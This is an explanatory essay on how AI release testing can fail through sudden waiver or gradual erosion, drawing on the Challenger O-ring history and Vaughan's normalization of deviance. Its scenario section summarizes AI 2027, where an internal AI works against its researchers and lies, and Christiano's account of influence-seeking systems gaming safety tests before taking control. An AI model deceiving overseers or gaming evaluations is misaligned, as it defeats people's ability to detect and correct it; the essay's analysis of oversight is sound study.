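# Gradual Erosion or Emergency Suspension: Two Ways AI Safety Testing Can Fail

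## What does it mean for testing to erode, and what does it mean to suspend it?

AI companies usually check a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks without human guidance. A release test is a check for dangerous abilities or behavior that a model should pass before release.

AI safety testing can fail even when each test is well designed. A company may decide in a crisis to skip the tests (emergency suspension), or it may test each model slightly less than the one before until little testing remains (gradual erosion). A safeguard against suspension may not work against erosion. For example, forbidding executives to waive a test makes suspension harder but doesn't prevent erosion, because testing can decline without anyone waiving a test.

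### Release tests and who runs them

A release test starts from a threshold, a level of ability at which a model would make some severe harm much easier. The company writes the threshold down, designs tests for it, runs them on the new model and compares the results with the threshold. If the model is near or over it, the company should add safeguards before release or hold the model back. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model counts as "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It counts as "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one.

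The tests vary. For its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. It also had the model attempt some of the steps in acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. According to METR, a nonprofit that also evaluates models, companies most often test a model's ability to help with biological weapons, conduct cyberattacks and automate AI research. Some also check whether a model could copy itself from server to server, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive its developers.

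The developer runs most of these tests. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run others. In July 2026 the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give outside evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily, so an evaluator has to "stay on their good side". Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its use is capped.

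A company's commitment to test its models rests mostly on a document it wrote itself, called a safety framework, which is a published set of rules on which tests and safeguards its most capable models require. METR counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025, and the strength of their commitments varies considerably. All but Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA state when or how often they will test. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Nine of the twelve give conditions under which they would halt a release, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities so that the tests do not underestimate it. All twelve allow for later changes to the rules. As of late 2026, the law does not change this much. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice has its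 signatories define measurable tiers of risk, but developers still decide most of the contents.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, object that the same organizations define, conduct and enforce the tests that should constrain them. They compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. This description seems fair, and it makes it harder to say that a company has failed to test, because the standard is largely the company's own and the company may change it. An open and deliberate change is an announced revision, which differs from both a waiver, a signed permission to proceed although the model has not met a requirement, and a drift that nobody noticed. If a framework sets no schedule of tests, there is strictly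 speaking no schedule to suspend.

### One company, ten releases

Suppose that a company's framework requires 28 days of testing before each release, and that the company releases ten models over two years.

In one version of its history, the company tests the first six models for the full 28 days. In the week when testing of the seventh should begin, a cyberattack shuts down hospitals in several countries. Officials ask for the new model at once because it is good at finding the flaws that the attackers use. The chief executive signs a dated memorandum that waives the tests for this model only and gives the reason, and the model is released untested. The company then tests models eight, nine and ten for the full 28 days.

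In the other version, testing time shrinks without an attack or a memorandum. The first model gets 28 days of testing. The second is a modest update and its launch date has already slipped, so the team finishes in just under 24. Nothing goes wrong, so the third model gets about 20. Each model gets 15 percent less testing than the one before it, and the tenth gets six and a half days.

A cut of 15 percent leaves 0.85 of the previous amount, so nine such cuts leave 0.85⁹ of the original, or about 23 percent. People can miss the decline as it happens because the tenth model gets only a little over one day less testing than the ninth, even though it gets over 21 days less than the framework requires. Over all ten releases, the company completes 252 of the required 280 days in the version with the cyberattack, and about 150 in the version without it. These totals do not show which history is worse,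 because that depends heavily on what the untested seventh model could do.

An emergency suspension is a single decision, made on a specific date and justified by a crisis, to skip or set aside required tests. Gradual erosion is a decline in testing that happens in small steps over many releases.

Days are a crude measure. A team that automates its work may do in ten days what used to take 28, and in that case nothing has eroded. Erosion is harder to spot when a company spends the full 28 days but tries less hard to draw out what the model can do, drops the outside evaluator, or accepts as a pass a result that would once have stopped the release. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organization can even complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. They also worry that each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for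 the next, even as the models grow more capable. That concern is real but separate, because testing that stays constant while models improve may become inadequate without eroding in the sense used here.

### A decline and its causes

An outsider with good enough records could observe gradual erosion without knowing what anyone in the company thought. Why it happened is a separate question. One possible explanation is the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which people sincerely come to see a departure from their own standard as normal. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with an older account, the "amoral calculator", in which managers know they are breaking a safety norm, weigh the pros and cons, and go ahead.

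The company that cut its testing from 28 days to six and a half could have done so for several reasons. Perhaps the finance department cut the testing budget every quarter, and the testers protested in writing each time that they could no longer do the job properly. Perhaps the board decided at the start that being first was worth some extra risk, and recorded a plan for shorter tests in its minutes. Or perhaps, by the tenth release, everyone involved believed that six and a half days was enough for a thorough test. The numbers are the same in all three cases, but only in the last have people normalized the shorter tests. Telling the cases apart would require evidence of what people believed, such as minutes, memos and testimony from those who did the work.

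Barkett and colleagues seem to blur this distinction in their account of the 737 MAX. The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. It began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing widened its authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. This is a clear example of safety margins shrinking step by step. But Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks, and that the company's culture led it to override their concerns under commercial pressure. People who know of a risk and proceed for commercial reasons seem much more like amoral calculators than like people whose sense of the normal has shifted. Both descriptions may be true of different people at Boeing, and the sequence of small changes is compatible with either.

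The remedy depends on the cause. If the budget is to blame, more money should help. If people have normalized the decline, Barkett and colleagues expect additional rules alone to do little, because normalization works through people who follow the rules. They want positive evidence that each new generation of systems is safe, independent of how earlier ones fared. Nobody at the imaginary company could then have justified 20 days for the third model by pointing to the second.

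### Five markers

Actual cases are messier than the two histories, and five questions help sort them. In these questions, the baseline is the standard people use to judge the next decision, either the original requirement or whatever they accepted last time. Production pressure is pressure from schedule, cost or competition that makes safety work look like delay.

| Marker | Emergency suspension | Gradual erosion |
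|---|---|---|
| Is there one dated act? | Yes | No; there are many small acts, some of which nobody recorded |
| Does a named person sign? | Yes, typically a waiver | Often nobody does, or someone signs routinely at every release |
| What triggers it? | A shock | The ordinary schedule, usually under production pressure |
| Does the baseline move? | No; the original requirement remains the standard | Yes; the last release becomes the standard |
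| Does the exception end? | Yes, on a set date or when the crisis passes | No; people no longer see an exception |

None of these markers decides a case by itself. An announced revision has a date and often a signature, but it need not involve an emergency. Signatures are also weak evidence because a company that signs a waiver before every release is eroding its testing, even though it documents each waiver. Small steps can be well documented, as were the changes to MCAS, each of which was accompanied by assessments.

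The trigger can also be hard to classify. A rival's first surprise launch is a shock, but if rivals launch something every month, launches are routine, and a company that cites each one as a shock is describing production pressure.

The last two markers are probably the most informative, although we can apply them only after some time has passed. A company may describe an exception as temporary in a memorandum. If it then renews the memorandum for the next two releases, people will start to plan around the exception, and the baseline will have begun to move.

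### Sudden and slow failure in published scenarios

Both patterns also appear in scenarios about how advanced AI might go wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, presents them as newer than accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. But a slow catastrophe is different from a slow decline in testing, and the best-known texts vary in how much they concern testing.

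*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025, follows an American company called OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind. OpenBrain gives one model, Agent-3-mini, to outside evaluators a week before release. An evaluator trains the model further on biological weapons data and finds that it can then give amateurs alarmingly effective instructions. No test is skipped, but OpenBrain sells the model despite the result, relying on the fact that users cannot easily trick it into misbehaving as long as it stays on the company's own servers.

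OpenBrain has also promised to share models with the UK's institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British at first learn nothing about the stronger systems it runs internally. People who test real models worry about a similar gap. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July 2026 that external deployment is no longer the important barrier. He argued that a clever model whose goals differ from its makers' will already do harm during training or internal tests.

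In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs that Agent-4, an internal system that does much of OpenBrain's research, is working against them. The safety team wants to suspend its use until they can complete further tests. Someone leaks their memo, the public is furious, and the question goes to an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers argue that the project depends on a system that may be hostile. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 internally, and in the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

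The vote for continued use loosely resembles an emergency suspension. The committee is deciding whether to keep using a suspect system inside the company, rather than waiving a test the system had to pass before release. The decision is a single dated act, but a committee makes it and no one person signs it. The trigger is mixed, because the leak forces a decision while the main argument for going on is a rivalry that is already months old. Later events in the race ending look more like a moving baseline. When the committee considers giving more freedom to the next system, Agent-5, its members recall that they already decided things were probably fine, and that nothing bad has happened since.

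In the slowdown ending, researchers do run the further tests. They isolate earlier copies of Agent-4, ask each the same questions, and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts the system down. This is fiction, so it cannot show how a real committee would vote. The writers composed the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them.

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow catastrophe and a sudden one. In the slow one, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime and complaints, companies raise profits, and these measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. There may be no "discrete point" at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the sudden one, AI systems that seek influence behave well for as long as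 it benefits them. They stop once humans could no longer recover from a general breakdown, most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

Christiano's essay does not discuss release tests or companies that skip them. It does say that testing whether a system seems nice can make things worse unless people are very careful, because an influence-seeking system would game whatever standard they applied. This concern is about tests that people do carry out, so it would remain even if every company followed its framework exactly. The crisis in the essay also triggers the machines' failure, whereas the crisis in an emergency suspension gives people a reason to stop checking the machines.

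In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose power to AI without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well in large part because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over this work, that need weakens, and firms or governments that insist on keeping humans in charge fall behind those that do not. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its instructions require. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a related hypothesis from Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which slowly accumulating damage allows a later triggering event to cause an irreversible collapse.

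*Gradual Disempowerment* mentions tests for dangerous abilities early on, as part of the governance work that other scenarios have inspired. Kulveit and colleagues later call for a broader range of evaluations, such as tests of how well models can sway people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies. They do not say that existing tests are shrinking, and their argument does not depend on it. So it seems that the company with ten releases could test every model for the full 28 days, and the loss of human influence they describe could still happen.

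## Was Challenger lost through years of drift or one night's decision?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Engineers had been finding damage to the seals in joints like this one since 1981, but NASA had kept flying. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them.

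The Challenger accident involved both a slow decline in standards and a decision one night that people can date almost to the minute. Investigators, scholars and participants have disagreed about which explains the accident. The decline seems to explain more, mainly because the managers who made the decision that night relied on standards that had already slipped.

### A joint with two seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Where two segments met, the rim of one (the tang) slotted into the rim of the other (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint, one behind the other, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push the putty toward the first ring, the primary, so that the air trapped between the putty and the ring would force the ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the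 secondary ring was meant to seal the joint.

Thiokol borrowed much of the design from the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket. But on the Titan, the insulation of neighboring segments fitted tightly together and took most of the pressure. Thiokol's O-rings had to take it themselves, with only the putty in front of them. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter in the presidential Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all.

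The boosters had field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site, and a separate joint at the nozzle. A field joint failed on Challenger, but some of the most alarming earlier damage was in nozzle joints.

### The backup that NASA stopped counting on

In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. Thiokol had predicted that the tang and clevis would bend toward each other and squeeze the O-rings tighter. The two parts bent apart instead, opening a gap of up to 0.052 inches at the primary ring. Thiokol's engineers did not believe that this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no further tests to check it.

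Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, reacted very differently. Leon Ray reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos that his branch chief, John Q. Miller, signed and sent to the motor's chief engineer. In the first, in January 1978, Ray warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure" if the joint did not seal properly. In the second, a year later, he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and pointed out that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. The Commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo.

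In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. The "1" meant that the joint's total failure could destroy the shuttle, and the "R" meant that it had a backup. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

A year later, after the second shuttle flight (STS-2), inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring. It was the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Marshall did not log it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the top-level Flight Readiness Review for the next flight. Flight Readiness Reviews were a series of meetings, starting with the contractor and ending at NASA headquarters, held to certify that a shuttle was ready to fly.

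New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. On December 17 they removed the "R", which classified the joint as a single point of failure. The joint now violated a NASA requirement that such a system be able to survive one failure and still complete the mission safely. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight took off. Two NASA officials told the Commission that the agency approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection. The waiver bypassed the formal control board for program requirements, although representatives of the board signed it.

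There is good evidence that many of the people involved believed the joint was safe, though the paperwork can look cynical. Weeks recalled that people in the program considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, thought the backup would work unless a joint's parts fit together unusually badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying with one working seal, told investigators that he thought the joint was "already 1R". Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed it as 1R long after NASA had changed the classification.

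### Damage within the margin

On flight 41-B in February 1984, hot gas eroded primary rings in both a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch. NASA accepted some erosion on future flights on that basis. The margin was 0.005 inches, or about 5.5 percent of the predicted maximum.

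Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that this was about two and a half times the worst erosion seen in a field joint. But future erosion could be worse than any seen so far, so the real margin could be smaller. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix he wrote as a member of the Commission, objected to a similar claim of a "safety factor of three". If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. He also criticized the model behind the erosion estimates because it rested on a fitted curve, and some of the data lay at twice the curve's value and some at half.

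One of NASA's own checks probably made the damage worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to look for leaks. The putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 psi to 200. The higher pressure opened holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes focused hot gas onto the primary ring. Inspectors found field-joint damage on one of the nine flights before the change to 200 psi. The Commission's list of flights shows damage or signs of heat on six of the fifteen afterwards, although its text puts the share at over half. In the nozzle joint, the share of flights with problems rose from 12 percent at 50 psi to 88 percent at 200. NASA had also switched to a new putty in 1983, so pressure may not explain the whole increase. Still, Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both testified that they knew of the link. They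 kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a faulty ring.

Flight 51-C was the first clear warning about cold. It took off in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature yet. Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. The version that reached headquarters was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

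Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the secondary ring had only a fraction of a second to seal.

In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed. He blamed the weaker leak check that NASA was still using on that joint, which could have passed a faulty ring.

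Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until staff fixed the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights and then for Challenger's last. He described the constraint as a requirement to present the latest data at each review and show that the damage remained within past experience. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why he had not also put a constraint on the field joint, since the failure in the nozzle joint cast doubt on the analysis of both. Mulloy said he had not really thought about it, then suggested that field joints had always sealed and had already had the stronger leak check.

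NASA's senior shuttle managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still working on a solution. Russell testified that Thiokol did so at Marshall's request. Staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, so the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

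Not everyone at Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 the seal specialist Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. He called it a mistake to fly "without fear of failure" while looking for a fix. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report in October with the word "HELP!" because colleagues kept delaying the team working on the seals. He thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but by his own account he did not tell the right people.

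### Two and a half hours on the telephone

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Another chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, lists 34 participants in that evening's conference call, 16 from NASA and 18 from Thiokol. The call ran from 8:45 to 11:15 p.m. and linked Florida, Alabama and Utah.

Thiokol's engineers argued that cold would harden the O-rings, thicken the grease around them and make the joint seal more slowly. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. That was their temperature on flight 51-C, when the engineers had seen their worst leakage past a field-joint ring. So even the people who wanted to stop the launch set their limit at the coldest temperature already flown, although the joint had nearly failed at that temperature.

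They could not say how much worse a colder launch would be. When someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly answered that much more had blown past on 51-C, but he admitted that he could not quantify his concern.

Mulloy rejected the recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy said he might have used some of those words, but only in arguing that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch. He then asked for five minutes off the line.

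The break lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their objections again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, then made the decision. Many accounts describe this as a vote, while the Commission calls it a final management review.

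The executives agreed that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed to seal. NASA had officially stopped relying on the secondary ring in 1982. Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. When NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked for further comments, nobody objected.

Kilminster signed the recommendation and sent it by fax. Mulloy and Reinartz then called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained that the matter belonged at his level because nobody had broken a launch rule or needed a waiver.

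During the call, the burden of proof reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the switch until days later. Feynman showed how hard that would have been to prove. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so even someone who knew exactly what would happen the next day would have been wrong about five of the six if they had claimed that cold would make these joints fail.

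Something similar happened the next morning, when Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that a launch was safe with so much ice on the pad. The Commission concluded that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident. But it also found that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

### What 24 successful flights could prove

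Mulloy's appeal to 24 earlier flights sounds like strong evidence. To see how strong it is, suppose that every flight has the same independent chance *p* of destroying the shuttle. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest failure rate compatible with such a record at 95 percent confidence is the one that gives the record a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

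A record of 24 flights without a loss could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 11.7 percent per flight, or more than one flight in nine. The actual rate may have been lower, since the record was consistent with a wide range of rates.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 safe flights before Challenger was lost were little help in choosing between the estimates, because the chance of such a record was about 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were. To establish the managers' figure at 95 percent confidence from safe flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 of them, which would have taken some 12,500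 years at its target of 24 launches a year.

Other evidence pointed to a much higher risk. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. Engineers disagreed about the failure rate of the shuttle's main engines. Those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and those at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

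The calculation also assumes that all flights are alike, but Challenger's last was much colder than the others. The Commission put its joint temperature at 31°F. On the night of the call, people compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included: field-joint rings suffered damage or heating on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 0.3 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because people chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, a simple chart of all 24 flights would have given Boisjoly much of the evidence he lacked.

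### Bad decision or accepted practice?

The Commission called the launch decision flawed. It found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition, and that they would probably have waited if they had known. It criticized Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally, and concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". But it also found that NASA and Thiokol had been accepting growing risks before that night, apparently because they "got away with it last time".

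Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from this case, which she studied for about a decade before publishing *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she first took it for a typical example of misconduct, in which managers broke rules under pressure to launch. After reading the original documents, she concluded that the Commission had misunderstood how NASA people talked and made decisions. In an account quoted by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she then examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. For example, the commissioners had heard the word "waiver" as an admission of recklessness, but a waiver was a formal procedure.

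On this view, NASA's engineers and managers accepted more and more erosion because their analyses convinced them it was safe, in what Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The decision on the last night then followed the same norms as earlier ones. People who wanted to change a launch rule were expected to bring data, and Thiokol's engineers brought charts they had previously used to support launches.

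Vaughan is persuasive about the waivers, but people seem to have followed the rules less completely than her account suggests. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program manager's level, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Even where people did follow procedure, their compliance does not fully answer the Commission's criticism, because the procedure let one manager impose a constraint and then waive it six times without his superiors finding out.

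Vaughan also rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. Feynman meant that each safe flight became an argument for accepting the same risk again. The record partly supports both. Thiokol's engineers calculated and tested how much erosion a ring could survive, so they were not simply relying on luck. But their numbers were too weak to justify the confidence people placed in them, and a ring that lost 0.171 inches to erosion should have made this obvious.

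McDonald's account is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a blog post comparing her book with his 2009 memoir, reports his claim that Thiokol was under commercial pressure because NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract. Together, these could have cost the company over a billion dollars. The post concludes that executives put business ahead of safety, a conclusion it calls "directly at odds" with Vaughan's account. It also says McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation, though Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature. Boisjoly testified that he felt Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch.

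Vaughan answers this in part by pointing out that even NASA's harshest critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, did not accuse anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. Mason said the remarks from NASA made little difference to him, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. McDonald's conduct also shows how widely people shared the old norms. He had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. According to Mulloy and Hardy, just before the break he also urged Kilminster to consider that the secondary ring was in a position to seal, which Hardy took as support for launching. During the break, however, McDonald argued for a delay.

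McDonald seems more convincing about the half hour in Utah, and Vaughan about the years before it. No new test result came in between 10:30 and 11 p.m., and the engineers did not change their minds. But an important customer had objected, and that pressure explains the reversal better than sincere habit does. Still, the executives had a respectable technical argument for reversing themselves only because NASA and Thiokol had already accepted erosion, a margin based on past damage, and a backup ring that NASA had officially ruled out. Under the original standard, the damage on STS-2 would have grounded the shuttle in 1981, and nobody would have needed to argue about the cold.

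### Erosion with a decision at the end

By the five markers, the years before the accident look like gradual erosion. There were many small acts, and nobody recorded some of them, such as the acceptance of the damage on STS-2. Officials signed others, including the 1983 waiver, but the decline continued. The trigger was usually the next scheduled flight. The baseline moved from no contact with hot gas to some erosion, and then to whatever was within past experience. The 1983 waiver had no end date, and Mulloy renewed his exception to the launch constraint at every flight.

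The decision on the night of January 27 resembles an emergency suspension only in that it had a date and a signature. No crisis required Challenger to fly the next morning, and the unexpected cold was a reason to wait. No one set aside a requirement for that flight while keeping it in force for the next. Mulloy held that the existing rules already allowed the launch. The argument was over whether to add a limit, and by then the people who wanted one had to prove that it was necessary.

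Feynman found that standards had slipped similarly for the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the O-rings or that night's decision. NASA seems at first to have followed US aviation regulators' rule that an engine part must run in tests for twice its certified life. After cracks appeared at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, NASA made that the limit, which removed the twofold margin. The regulators counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA defended its limit partly by counting only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

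## How do organizations stop noticing that their standards have moved?

NASA's engineers and managers reviewed the damage to the shuttle's O-rings many times and wrote down much of what they decided, so carelessness explains little of what happened. Diane Vaughan proposed a theory of how people can follow a careful review procedure and still lose sight of their own standard. Other researchers have studied similar declines at a ferry company, at an airline and in the military, and they give different accounts of the causes.

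### A review that moves its own standard

Vaughan found that NASA repeated five steps when the booster joints behaved unexpectedly:

1. A signal of potential danger appeared, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. Officials acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched the shuttle.

When a later flight came back with new damage, the steps began again. The original design allowed no erosion, but reviewers compared the new damage with damage they had already accepted. The standard slipped because an exception in one review became the baseline for the next.

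Vaughan's *Changing NASA* (2006), a chapter she wrote after working on the staff of the investigation into the 2003 loss of another shuttle, Columbia, stresses the first decision to accept damage. The safety margin that engineers calculated for that damage gave them an argument for accepting worse damage later.

A limit based on past experience can rise even if the machine is not getting worse. Suppose that damage varies at random from flight to flight. The second flight then has a 1 in 2 chance of showing the worst damage so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Over 24 flights, the expected number of new records after the first flight is

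1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24 ≈ 2.8

If reviewers accept each record level of damage as the new limit, they will raise the limit almost three times by chance alone, and flights with little damage will never lower it.

The pattern of damage also made the danger hard to recognize. Vaughan calls the signals mixed, weak and routine. Mixed signals came when a flight with little or no erosion followed one with bad erosion, and engineers concluded that they had solved the problem. Weak signals came from damage that exceeded the accepted limit, but in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Routine signals came from damage so frequent that people took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each successful mission strengthened the belief that the problem did not threaten the crew.

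### Why nobody stopped the cycle

Vaughan traces NASA's failure to pause and study the problem properly back to the White House and Congress, which gave the agency too little money for its goals, some of which were overambitious to begin with. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure each year's funding. Under this pressure, the technical culture of the Apollo years became what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which people valued efficiency, deadlines, hierarchy and following rules.

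NASA still stopped flying when it found an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it would not delay flights for a full analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. The emphasis on rules also led people who had followed every procedure to believe that they had done everything possible to make the mission safe.

NASA had several safety offices and a four-level readiness review that could have stopped the cycle. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody is hiding it. Senior officials depended on the project teams for both the data and its interpretation. When a team concluded that some erosion was acceptable, it passed that conclusion up the hierarchy, and reviewers approved it. NASA's internal safety staff depended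 on the agency for money and authority, and could not run their own tests to challenge the engineers. An external safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely.

Structural secrecy can persist even when information is fully shared. NASA's leaders could have received every chart and still missed the danger, because the charts came with an interpretation that made the damage look ordinary. More reporting would help only if someone outside the project could question that interpretation.

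### Sincere belief or cold calculation

The main rival to Vaughan's theory is the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which people knowingly trade safety for gain. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, attributes this view of the Challenger accident to the Rogers Commission and the press.

People who take a calculated risk have a reason to conceal it, whereas people who think the risk is normal will discuss it openly and sign their names to it. Larger fines or a greater chance of getting caught should also deter the calculators, but should have much less effect on people who do not believe they are doing anything dangerous. An open record does not prove sincerity, however, because a calculator may expect that nobody will read the minutes.

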